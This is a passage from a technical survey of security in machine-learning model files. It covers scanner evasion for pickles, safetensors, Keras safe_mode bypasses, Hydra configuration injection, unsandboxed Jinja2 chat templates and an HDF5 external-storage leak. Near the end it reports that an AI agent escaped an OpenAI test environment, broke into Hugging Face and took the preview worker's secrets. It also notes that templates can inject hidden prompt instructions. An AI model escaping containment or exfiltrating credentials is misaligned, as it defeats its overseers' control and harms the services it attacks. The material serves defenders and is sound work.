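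- In the package variant, the model calls a function from a public Python package that can run code, and its instructions tell the victim to install that package.
- In the external-module variant, the function is in a separate code file that comes with the model.
- In the overwritten-module variant, the victim installs a tampered package that replaces a class found on most allowlists. The model then calls that class by its trusted name.

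The first two variants also need the victim to turn off PyTorch's restriction. The third does not.

The researchers inserted each attack into 1,000 real models and ran five open-source tools on the results, along with 3,000 good models.

| Tool | Package variant (of 1,000) | External module (of 1,000) | Overwritten module (of 1,000) | Good models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
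| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The overwritten-module variant had an average evasion rate of 63% across the five tools, but results varied widely. Two tools missed every file, PyTorch's loader missed 96%, ModelTracer missed 18% and Fickling missed none. Fickling's perfect score means little because it also flagged 94% of the benign models.

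*ShadowPickle* reports evading ten scanners and four hubs. Hugging Face runs five of the ten scanners, which the researchers tested by uploading a few sample models there. None of the five flagged the overwritten-module sample, but Hugging Face's version of PickleScan marked the other two variants as suspicious because they used functions that were not on its allowlist. Hugging Face was the only one of the four hubs with working scanners to evade, since ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models and OpenCSG's scanner did not scan the upload.

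The overwritten-module variant defeats an allowlist because PyTorch's loader can check that a name is on its list but cannot detect that somebody has replaced the class behind it. The variant only works if the victim has already installed the attacker's package, which means trusting the attacker's code before loading any model. This is a danger for users who install whatever packages a model's instructions list. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 files listing packages to install among the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories. A hub's worker should be safe from this variant as long as it runs a fixed set of packages and never installs any for an uploader.

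### Why a denylist stays incomplete

The open-source denylist scanners did badly in both studies, and there is a general argument that they always will. It has five premises:

1. A pickle can name any function that Python can import on the victim's machine.
2. Many functions with ordinary names pass their arguments on to a dangerous function. A file can use one of these without naming the dangerous function at all.
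3. Nobody has a full list of such functions. Python's libraries are very large, they change with every release, and no reliable automatic test separates the safe functions from the unsafe ones.
4. A denylist permits everything that is not on it.
5. An attacker needs only one omission, and can test files in private against an open-source scanner until one passes.

At any given time, therefore, a denylist very probably has gaps, and a patient attacker can find one. The 133 functions from Liu and colleagues, all from a single project, are good evidence for the second and third premises.

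The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a machine with a fixed set of packages has a finite number of functions, and a defender could in principle review them all. But a hub scans files without information about its users' machines. Even on a single machine, listing the few functions that harmless models need would be less work than reviewing every function.

Liu and colleagues are also sceptical of allowlists in scanners. Libraries keep adding functions that legitimate models use, so a general allowlist soon flags good files, as Fickling did. This is a fair objection to a single list for every library, but it has less force against PickleBall, which can produce a new policy whenever a library changes.

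Defenders of scanning can accept this argument and still reply that an incomplete scanner can be useful. Many attackers reuse old code, and ModelScan's denylist caught 75 of the 84 malicious files (89%) in the PickleBall test. Evading the denylist takes extra work, which some attackers won't do. When researchers disclose a gap, the developers can close it and the hub can rescan its old files.

In practice, this reply holds for known malware, though the 89% figure is probably too high, since nearly all of those files were in the collection because some scanner had already found them. It is much less reassuring about an attacker who prepares a file for one particular hub, so a clean scan is a poor reason to open a stranger's pickle file with an unrestricted loader.

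### Learning from the mix of instructions

*SafePickle*, from February 2026, proposes a scanner that does not rely on lists of names. The scanner disassembles a pickle without running it and calculates each opcode's share of the instructions. If 20 of a file's 1,000 instructions are REDUCE, the value for REDUCE is 2%. A classifier then compares these shares with those of the files it was trained on. The method assumes that malicious files have an unusual structure whichever function they call.

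Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested several classifiers on 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. They labelled the files themselves after converting each one into readable Python. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It detected 87.5% of the malicious files in the test and correctly classified 96.9% of the benign ones.

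They report this as an F1 score of 90%, compared with 63% for the best existing scanner. An F1 score combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The two figures do not seem quite comparable, because the 90% matches an average of separate scores for malicious and good files, whereas the scores for PickleScan and ClamAV count malicious files only. For malicious files alone, the random forest scores about 82%, still the highest.

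The classifier did worse on files from a different source, the PickleBall collection. Without retraining, it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 61% of the good ones. The researchers report an F1 score of 81%, ahead of PickleBall's 76%. But with the 82 malicious and 255 good files they list, those rates give a score of about 59%, while the same calculation reproduces PickleBall's 76%. The ordinary PickleScan scored 87%, so the claim that the learned scanner beats existing tools is not true of this collection. Retraining on the new collection brought the share of good files passed back up to 96%, which suggests that a hub would need to keep retraining the classifier as the mix of uploads changed.

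The comparisons with other scanners also depend heavily on how the researchers configured those scanners. In their test, ModelScan flagged every benign file in the PickleBall collection, whereas Kellas and colleagues had found that it flagged only 16 of 252.

A learned scanner may still be useful alongside the others. *SafePickle* detected all nine evasive files that its developers rebuilt from *The Art of Hide and Seek*. It also detected all five files in a small set of real malware, while PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. It takes less than a millisecond per file. However, an attacker who knows that a classifier looks at the mix of opcodes can try to imitate an ordinary mix, and these tests did not include files designed to do this.

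### False alarms when malware is rare

Even a scanner that does well in tests can be hard to use on a hub, because nearly all the files it scans are harmless. Suppose a hub scans one million files, 100 of them malicious, with a scanner that detects 95% of malicious files and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 95 malicious files and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Good | Total |
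|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106. The general formula is

share of correct alarms = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of files that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is very small, the result depends mostly on how p compares with f. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would only improve the share of correct alarms from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

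This makes alarms difficult to act on. If the hub deleted every flagged file, it would remove about 105 good files for each malicious one. Having a person review each flagged file for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours. If the hub passed the warnings on to its users, they would learn that warnings are usually wrong.

One malicious file in 10,000 is a reasonable assumption. Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier project that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or one in 8,400. The measured rate can be much lower, depending on what a search looks for. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub and reported five malicious ones (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Those five used GGUF, a different file format, so this is not a count of malicious pickles.

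Most false-alarm rates from published tests are too high or too uncertain for scanning a million files. ModelScan raised 16 false alarms in 252 files, a rate that would produce about 63,000 in a million. ModelTracer raised none in 3,000, but a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a 5% chance of the same result, and would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million files.

A second check on the flagged files helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, an independent second scanner would leave about 90 malicious files and 100 good ones flagged, few enough for people to review. Two scanners that look for the same function names will tend to be wrong about the same files, so the second check should use a different method, such as running the file on an isolated machine.

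A restricted loader avoids most of this problem because it refuses any file that needs an unlisted function, whether or not the file is malicious. It therefore also rejects some harmless files. PyTorch's loader rejected 1.8% of the popular text-generation models in the *ShadowPickle* test, 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories, and 38% of the PickleBall collection, which deliberately included libraries with unusual classes. Even the lowest rate may annoy a user who needs one of the rejected models, but for a hub that loads files only to build previews, a rejection just leaves one page without a preview.

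## Safer file formats and the code that ships beside the weights

A restricted loader keeps pickle but blocks most of the functions that a file can reference. The alternative is a format that cannot reference functions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. Such a format removes most of the danger from the weights file, but a program also needs information on how to arrange the weights into a working model. That information often comes from other files in the same repository, some of which can run code.

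### What a data-only format can promise

A data-only format stores values such as numbers and text, and has no instruction for importing or calling anything. A correct reader will return either values or an error, whatever the file contains. This protection applies only to reading the file, and another program may still run one of those values as code.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse: whether a file describes a model as data or as code, and whether the file is self-contained, meaning that a program can rebuild the whole model from it. XGBoost, a library for a simpler kind of machine learning, comes close to storing whole models safely as data. All its models share one fixed structure, so the library already has the code and the file only has to supply values.

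Neural networks differ in structure, so a self-contained model file has to list the parts to build, and the loader has to turn that list into Python objects. If the loader builds whatever the list names, it can run an attacker's code even though the list is plain text.

### Safetensors byte by byte

Safetensors avoids this by not being self-contained. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file begins with eight bytes that hold a whole number, N. The next N bytes are a JSON header, and the rest is raw numbers. For each array, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets marking where the array's bytes begin and end within the raw numbers.

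A comment in the format's source code, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, contains a complete file of 84 bytes:

| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 60 | The header is 60 bytes long |
| 9–68 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | One array, "test", with two rows and two columns of 32-bit whole numbers, in bytes 0 to 16 of the data |
| 69–84 | Sixteen zero bytes | The four numbers, all zero |

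The reader checks the arithmetic before it returns any array. For each one, it requires that

end − begin = (product of the shape) × (bits per number) ÷ 8

In the example, the array occupies 16 − 0 = 16 bytes, which matches 2 × 2 × 32 ÷ 8. The first array must begin at offset 0, and each later array must begin where the previous one ended. The file's total length must equal 8 + N + the last offset, here 8 + 60 + 16 = 84. These checks ensure that arrays cannot overlap and that a tiny file cannot declare an enormous array. The reader also rejects any header longer than 100 million bytes.

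An early version of the reader accepted extra data after the last array. In its audit of the format, *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), Trail of Bits warned that an attacker could use this to make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. A scanner might then read the file as one format while a loader read it as the other. The rule about total length now excludes such trailing data. The auditors made ten findings, none of high severity.

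PyTorch's *Safetensors* page says that loading a Safetensors file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". The design supports this for the format's own reader, because the file cannot express a function call. An attacker would need a bug in the reader, which Hugging Face put at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the library that reads HDF5, an older format.

Smaller problems remain. The specification forbids giving two arrays the same name, but Hugging Face warns that some readers may not enforce this, so two programs could load different weights from one file. The reader also does not check the weights themselves, which may include infinities or a backdoor.

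The header can also have an entry named `__metadata__` for notes about the model. Its values must be text, which the safetensors reader returns without interpreting. The library that called the reader determines how that text is used.

### GGUF, ONNX and other containers

GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. A single GGUF file holds the weights and a set of named settings, and llama.cpp supplies the code for each type of model. The file therefore doesn't need to name functions, though its settings can include a chat template, which some software evaluates. Programs that read GGUF files also need to check sizes and offsets carefully, particularly if they are written in C++, which does less to prevent memory errors than Rust, the language of the safetensors library.

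ONNX files also describe the model's calculation. Each step must use one of a limited set of operators, such as matrix multiplication, which the software running the model already implements. Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely for this reason, although external libraries can add operators. The developers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, call ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models. However, converters do not support many scikit-learn models, and a converted model is much less suitable for further training. A single ONNX file cannot exceed two gigabytes, so larger models keep their weights in separate files, and the loader has to check where those file names point.

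A fixed set of operators only helps if the operators are harmless. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores a calculation as data, but TensorFlow's developers warn against loading untrusted SavedModels, even though Hugging Face's comparison of formats marks the format as safe. Digregorio and colleagues cite research showing that a malicious model can use TensorFlow's operations to access files and the network.

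### Keras and its safe mode

Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as a ZIP archive. A JSON file in the archive lists the layers, and the loader finds each layer's class and builds the layer from it. One type of layer, Lambda, can contain Python bytecode, the compiled form of a Python program. Keras therefore has a `safe_mode` option, on by default, which is meant to reject Lambda layers that contain code.

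The first CVE against safe mode, CVE-2025-1550, could be exploited without a Lambda layer. Digregorio and colleagues found that the JSON file could name a function from any Python module as if it were a layer, and Keras would import and call it. Keras 3.9 limited imports to a short list of modules, mostly Keras's own.

Attackers could misuse some of Keras's own functions. JFrog's *Keras untrusted model arbitrary file write* (2025) describes a way to overwrite files on the victim's machine even with safe mode on (CVE-2025-8747). Digregorio and colleagues found the weakness independently and showed that a model could also switch safe mode off while loading (CVE-2025-9906). Keras then began checking that each imported object was of a kind it is designed to save, and blocked several internal functions by name.

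When loading older Keras models from HDF5 files, the loading function accepted the safe mode setting but ignored it without a warning. When Digregorio and colleagues reported this, Google's security team declined to treat it as a vulnerability and told them, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." The Keras developers fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-9905) anyway, in version 3.11.3.

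INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49655* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a later bypass in which a layer for wrapping PyTorch modules could run code despite safe mode. The flaw affected versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 and had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) reported that version 3.13.0 would load an attacker's SavedModel through another type of layer, even with safe mode on. The attacker's code then ran when somebody used the model.

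Two flaws from July 2026 affect programs that rebuild layers without first turning on safe mode. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), version 3.14.0 treated an unset safe mode as off. The security company Corgea found that version 3.15.0 treats it as on. But INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) reports that in 3.15.0 the layer for PyTorch modules could still open a pickle without restriction when safe mode was unset.

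These eight CVEs in two years have a common cause. The Keras loader builds objects specified in the file, and several of those objects can load something else, such as a pickle or another model. Developers have to find and guard each of these routes separately. A hub that opens Keras files should therefore isolate the process that loads them and treat safe mode as an extra check.

Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, had similar flaws. It also stores models as JSON and asks the user to approve any unfamiliar types before loading. Digregorio and colleagues found that the check and the loader relied on different fields in the file, so a user could approve a harmless-looking type and load a different function. Version 0.12.0 fixed this. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use Hugging Face to distribute files that exploited the Keras and Skops flaws, without triggering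 its scanners.

### Python files in the repository

Many models can run code without any of these tricks, because their publishers openly ask users for permission. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes code for common model designs. If a model has a new design, its publisher can put Python files in the repository, and the user can load them by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The library then downloads and imports the files, which runs their code regardless of the format of the weights.

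Siddiq and colleagues measured how often model repositories rely on custom code on five platforms. They counted a repository if it had the "custom code" tag or contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries look for. They found 36,697 such repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74% of the total. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 16 repositories on OpenMMLab and all 26 on PyTorch Hub relied on custom code. Some of the repositories counted on the larger platforms may work without their Python files, since a matching file name does not prove that the model needs the code.

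Repositories often include scripts that never run during loading, so the researchers traced which code the loading files could reach. This reduced the set from 128,487 Python files to 67,009, which they checked with four tools. Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in source code, CodeQL can also follow data through a program, and YARA searches for signatures of known malware.

| Tool | Hugging Face repositories flagged (of 36,697) | Most common finding |
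|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | `assert` statements, a minor matter of style (78% of issues) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Unsafe deserialisation (65% of classified weaknesses) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing (98% of alerts) |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | The signature of a 3D graphics format (83% of matches) |

These figures are weak evidence of how many repositories are malicious. Most of Bandit's issues are trivial, and YARA mainly matched file formats and virtual-machine checks. The Semgrep result is the most relevant here because it shows that a model's own Python code sometimes opens pickles, so code in a repository with safetensors weights can still unpickle another file.

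Siddiq and colleagues also ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories. None of the four tools reported anything in the code that runs during loading, which is unsurprising, since they mainly examine saved model files. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms fully isolated custom code while a model loaded. PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm that they trusted a repository, and OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution.

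The option's name doesn't seem to make the risk clear to everyone. The researchers examined more than 600 developer discussions and found that some people thought the option only allowed a library to read metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which means loading the files from one particular commit. Pinning prevents an attacker who later takes over the publisher's account from changing the code that gets loaded, but it doesn't help if that code was malicious to begin with.

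### Configurations that name an object to build

Some libraries run code from a repository without the user's approval, because they let a configuration file specify which Python object to build. Many do this with Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. In a Hydra configuration, the `_target_` field gives the full name of a class, and other fields give its arguments. For example, `_target_` might name PyTorch's class for a simple layer, with the layer's size as the arguments. Hydra's `instantiate` function imports the class and calls it with those arguments.

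Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that three libraries passed configurations from downloaded models to this function without checking them. The libraries' developers seem to have assumed that a target would always be a class, but `instantiate` accepts anything that Python can call. With safetensors weights, loading goes roughly like this:

1. The user gives the library the name of a model on Hugging Face.
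2. The library downloads the weights and a file named `config.json`.
3. It reads the JSON, which at this stage is only text and numbers.
4. It finds a section with a `_target_` field and passes that section to Hydra.
5. Hydra imports whatever the field names and calls it with the arguments in the file.

If the field names Python's `print` function and the argument is "hello", step 5 prints "hello" on the screen. Pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes have the same effect. The safetensors reader works correctly throughout but cannot prevent the call.

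The three libraries were NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL:

- **NeMo** packs a configuration and the weights into one archive. It had probably been vulnerable since 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used its format in January 2026. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304).
- **Uni2TS**, a library for forecasting, only loads safetensors weights. Its flaw was in the handling of `config.json`, and Salesforce fixed it on 31 July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584).
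- **FlexTok**, a library for processing images, also uses safetensors. It could read its configuration from the `__metadata__` entry of the weights file itself, turn the text back into structured data, and pass the result to Hydra. Its developers fixed this in June 2025.

FlexTok is the clearest exception to the promise on PyTorch's page. A safetensors file could run code without any accompanying files, but only when loaded by a library that treated the file's metadata as instructions.

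All three fixes use allowlists. NeMo's is the most thorough of those Palo Alto Networks describes. It finds every `_target_` in the configuration, including nested ones, and compares each name with a list of permitted packages. It then imports the object and checks what it is, because a permitted package can contain a reference to a dangerous function. Hydra's developers instead added a warning to the documentation and wrote a denylist, which they had not yet released in January 2026. According to the documentation, the list is incomplete.

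It is debatable whether Hydra itself is at fault. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-68508* treats the unrestricted choice of target as a flaw in Hydra, but `instantiate` is meant to call whatever the configuration names, which is reasonable when a developer wrote the configuration. The safest approach is for a library to keep its own fixed list of classes and take only simple values, such as sizes, from the downloaded file. Hugging Face's main libraries work this way.

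Palo Alto Networks had found no attacks that used these flaws as of December 2025. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a scanner that looks for such flaws, but its survey suggests that the problem may extend beyond three libraries. In October 2025 it identified more than 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. It did not establish how many of those passed untrusted configurations to `instantiate`.

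### Does moving to safetensors solve the problem?

Safetensors almost completely solves the problem of malware hidden in the weights. It would also stop most of the attacks seen so far, including all those that Ali and Case found in spring 2026. Fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories contain custom code, so most users can switch without having to trust a stranger's Python files.

The low percentage is less reassuring against a deliberate attacker, who controls the whole repository and can publish clean safetensors weights with a malicious Python file and instructions to turn on `trust_remote_code`. Attackers can also target a library that builds objects from configurations. If pickle became rare, at least some attackers would probably switch to these methods.

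A hub can show a model's size or list its layers by reading only the safetensors header, without importing the repository's Python files or building the model. Once it offers to run the model, it faces the same risks as a user who runs it.

### Adoption and the files left behind

Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026). Hugging Face says "tens of thousands of models" use it, which is a loose figure for a hub with more than two million. Qin and colleagues found pickle in under a tenth of new popular repositories, which is a better indication of current practice. Hugging Face is also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself can save models as safetensors.

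Safetensors has gained users partly because it is fast as well as safe. A program can read one array without loading the whole file, which matters when several processors share a model. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors, compared with ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files.

Older repositories have changed more slowly. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, followed 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated the format and were still active in 2024. Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool produced nearly all the safetensors files added to them. Of the repositories that gained one, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch file. Users who download such a repository are safer only if their software loads the safetensors file.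 A program that requests the PyTorch file by name will still open a pickle.

One reason to keep the old files is that existing programs may expect them. Safetensors also cannot store everything developers want to save. For example, XGBoost's documentation still recommends pickle when users need to keep the settings for further training. In discussions that Casey and colleagues read, some developers reported that converted models crashed, would not load or gave worse results, though these reports don't establish how common such problems are. One difficulty is that safetensors handles tied weights, which two parts of a model share, differently from PyTorch.

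Distrust of the conversion tool may be another reason. Anyone can ask it to convert a public PyTorch model, and it then sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. By August 2024 it had done this for 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted only 13.9% of the requests, and 83.5% were still open. Many owners may simply not have looked at them. Acceptance was higher in 2024, at 30.6%.

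Automatic conversion also creates a security risk, because the service has to open a pickle to convert it, which moves the danger from the user's machine to the service's. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer described how an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's converter, which opened uploaded models with `torch.load`. An attacker who controls a converter could alter other people's models during conversion, and the owners would receive the altered files from an account they had reason to trust.

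A hub can lower this risk by using PyTorch's restricted loader for conversions and keeping the token used to send pull requests out of the process that opens the file. It should also compare the arrays before and after conversion. This can reveal a faulty conversion, but it won't detect a backdoor in the original weights, because a correct converter copies the weights exactly.

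## Templates and dataset configurations that the server evaluates

A model with safetensors weights can still run code if the program that loads it treats some of the accompanying text as a template. A dataset's configuration can run code in the same way. In July 2026 an intruder used a template to run code on one of Hugging Face's preview workers. The intruder had already obtained the worker's secrets through an uploaded data file, without running any code.

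### How a template engine evaluates text

Jinja2 evaluates expressions between double curly braces in a template and inserts the results into the output. If the braces contain the variable `name` and the program supplies the value "Ada", the output contains "Ada". The `7*7` test for template injection works because Jinja2 turns `7*7` into 49 inside the braces but leaves it unchanged outside them.

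Expressions can also read an object's attributes and call its methods, with a dot followed by the attribute's or method's name. For example, `name.upper()` gives "ADA". Template writers need this for ordinary tasks such as printing the title of each book in a list.

Ordinary Jinja2 carries out these steps on real Python objects, which have many attributes besides those meant for outside use. Some lead to the object's class. A function written in Python also has an attribute that leads to the names available in its module, including Python's built-in functions, one of which executes text as code. Someone who controls the template can therefore start from a harmless object and follow attributes until they reach a function that runs commands. The program does not have to supply a dangerous object, because Jinja2 gives every template a few helper objects.

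This becomes a vulnerability when a stranger writes the template. It matters little when the same people write the program and its templates, as is usual on websites.

### What the sandbox restricts

Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode for untrusted templates, which checks attribute lookups and calls before carrying them out. It blocks attributes whose names begin with an underscore, which usually marks something internal in Python, and several others that also expose internals. It also blocks calls to functions that a programmer has marked as unsafe. A stricter version, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, also stops a template from changing the lists and dictionaries that the program passes to it. Arithmetic still works in both, so getting 49 from `{{ 7*7 }}` proves that a server evaluates templates but not that an attacker can run commands there.

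The sandbox has had gaps. Jinja2's developers fixed one, CVE-2025-27516, in version 3.1.6 in March 2025. Python strings have a formatting method whose placeholders can also read attributes, so the sandbox replaces this method with a checked version. But Jinja2's filter for fetching an attribute by name could give a template the unchecked method, which allowed an attacker to run code. The fix made the filter follow the same rules as other attribute lookups. The developers had already closed related gaps involving string formatting in 2016, 2019 and 2024.

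The sandbox has some of the weakness of a denylist, because it starts from a language built on Python and tries to block every way out. It has a better record than the pickle denylists, probably because one rule about underscores blocks most internal attributes. It still needs to be updated promptly, and a server that evaluates templates from untrusted users should not rely on it alone.

The sandbox also does not limit time or memory in general. A short template can produce a very large output, so Jinja2's developers advise running untrusted templates under separate time and memory limits.

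### Why language models come with a chat template

A language model continues a single text, but a chat application has a list of messages from different speakers. A program therefore has to join the messages into one text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Each family of models learns its own markers in training. If the program uses the wrong ones, the model may answer badly without an error message.

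Publishers therefore supply a chat template with the model to arrange messages in the way the model expects. The template has to handle conversations of any length and may have to treat some messages differently, for instance by adding tool descriptions only when the application offers tools. A fixed list of markers can't do this, but Jinja2 can because it has loops and conditions.

On Hugging Face, the template is often stored in the settings of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. A GGUF file can also store it in its metadata. So a repository whose weights are pure data may still contain a small program that a server runs for every conversation.

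Hugging Face's Transformers library renders these templates in the stricter sandbox. The llama.cpp program at first recognised common templates and formatted the messages with its own built-in code. This avoids running the publisher's template but doesn't work for templates that the program doesn't recognise. Its developers later added a template engine written in C++, which has no Python objects for a template to reach.

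Even a perfect sandbox would let a malicious template add text to the prompt, such as an instruction the user never wrote. That changes the model's behaviour without giving the attacker control of the server, so it is closer to a backdoor in the weights than to the flaws described here.

### Servers that left the sandbox out

The package llama-cpp-python lets Python programs use llama.cpp. In 2024, it rendered chat templates from GGUF files with ordinary Jinja2, so a malicious model file could run code on the machine that loaded it. The Hacker News (2026) gives this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, a severity score of 9.7 out of 10 and the nickname "Llama Drama". The flaw affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71, and version 0.2.72 fixed it by switching to the stricter sandbox.

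Two years later SGLang, a program for serving language models, turned out to have nearly the same flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the official record, dates from 20 April 2026. The flaw was in SGLang's reranking endpoint, a web address on the server that sorts documents by how well they match a query. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker publishes a model with code hidden in its chat template.
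2. An operator downloads the model and loads it into SGLang.
3. Somebody sends a request to the reranking endpoint.
4. SGLang renders the template with ordinary Jinja2, and the attacker's code runs with the server's permissions.

The request at step 3 can come from an ordinary user, so the attacker may never need to contact the server. The model can also load normally, so a scanner that monitors only the loading step would miss the attack, as it would the 19 malicious models from Ali and Case's search that took effect only in use.

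Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* traces the flaw to one function in the reranking code, which created an ordinary Jinja2 environment instead of a sandboxed one. The flaw's severity score was 9.8. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, recommended the stricter sandbox but got no response from SGLang's maintainers before publishing its advisory. The flaw was therefore public before an official fix was available. Wiz lists SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

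The Hacker News groups these two flaws with CVE-2025-61620 in vLLM, another model server, but that one was less serious, with a score of 6.5. vLLM let people include their own chat template in requests, and a malicious template could use up the server's processor time or memory. Version 0.11.0 fixed the flaw. A sandbox would not have been enough, because the problem was how much work a template could make the server do. A public server has little reason to accept templates in requests.

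The mistake in llama-cpp-python and SGLang is easy to repeat. Ordinary Jinja2 tutorials use the unsandboxed version, which renders every harmless chat template correctly, so normal tests will not catch the mistake. A team that runs a model server can search its code for places that create an ordinary Jinja2 environment and check where each template comes from. The search has to cover lesser-used features as well as the main chat function.

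### A data file that pointed to the worker's own files

The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left an OpenAI test environment through a flaw in a package proxy. Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes two flaws that the agent used to get in. Both were in the same "config-driven data loader", according to the timeline's summary, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The loader is the part of the preview worker that reads a dataset's configuration and opens the files listed in it.

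One flaw involved HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. Each array in an HDF5 file has a header that gives the type of number, the dimensions and where the numbers are stored. The numbers are usually in the same file, but a feature called external raw storage allows the header to name a different file, and the HDF5 library reads the numbers from there.

This is useful in a laboratory where, for example, a camera writes each picture as a plain file of numbers. A researcher can create a small HDF5 file that gives the picture's dimensions and points to the camera's file, without copying the data. An early design note, *External Files in HDF5*, proposed listing external file names in the header and also considered making several HDF5 files appear as one. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, says in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* that the feature has existed since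 the first full release in November 1998.

The agent uploaded HDF5 files that pointed to files on the preview worker. One target was the Linux file that contains a process's own environment variables, where the worker kept passwords and keys. The library opened the target with the worker's permissions and treated its bytes as the dataset's contents. The worker then returned them as dataset rows through Hugging Face's public interface, according to the news site Forkast. A single upload exposed the worker's secrets and its source code.

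None of the agent's code ran during this attack. The uploaded files were valid HDF5, and the library behaved as documented. The files would have passed a corruption check, and a scan for dangerous functions would have found none. The numbers in external storage have no header or other structure, so the library could not detect that it was reading a list of passwords instead of a picture.

The loader did not check the path, so a stranger's file could specify which local file to open, and the loader then showed the result to the stranger. The HDF Group calls this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate access misuses it on behalf of someone who has none. SSRF works the same way, except that the program sends a network request instead of opening a file. According to Elastic, a security software company, the agent had already tried to make the worker contact the cloud metadata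 service, but an allowlist for dataset URLs blocked the attempt.

Heber, who directs The HDF Group, reports in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (2026) that Hugging Face's repair changed how its dataset-processing software handles external references and did not involve an update to the HDF5 library. Other operators therefore cannot fix the same problem just by installing a newer version of HDF5.

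### Who should turn external storage off?

The HDF Group objected when a presentation at the Black Hat security conference called the incident an HDF5 vulnerability. It argues that this label misdirects defenders, because the flaw was in a service that opened untrusted files with too much access. It recommends that such services reject external storage unless they need it, restrict it to approved folders if they do, and keep credentials away from the process that reads the files.

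A program can inspect the references without following them. In h5py, the usual Python library for HDF5, each dataset object has a property that lists its external files, so a hub can refuse any dataset that has them. It needs similar checks for external links, which point to objects in other HDF5 files, and for virtual datasets, which assemble an array from several sources. HDF5 can also load plug-ins for tasks such as decompression, so the hub should control which plug-ins are available.

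The HDF Group's diagnosis is right about this incident, but it leaves every application developer to discover a little-known feature and turn it off. XML had a similar problem. An XML document can refer to an external file, and for years attackers used such references to make servers return local files. Many XML libraries eventually disabled these references by default, which protected applications whose developers had never heard of the feature. The HDF Group accepts some responsibility and is working on a profile for untrusted files that would turn off access to outside resources by default where appropriate. That would probably prevent more leaks than a warning in the documentation.

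Some researchers may publish an HDF5 file together with the raw files it describes, and their datasets would lose their previews if a hub rejected external storage. The hub could allow references to files in the same repository, but it would first have to work out the final location of each path, since a path that starts in an approved folder can lead out of it.

### A number field that was a template

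The other flaw involved fsspec, a Python library that lets programs read files in the same way from sources such as a local disk, a website or cloud storage. The beginning of a file's address determines where fsspec looks for it. If the address begins with `reference://`, fsspec uses a reference file, which makes selected parts of other files look like separate files.

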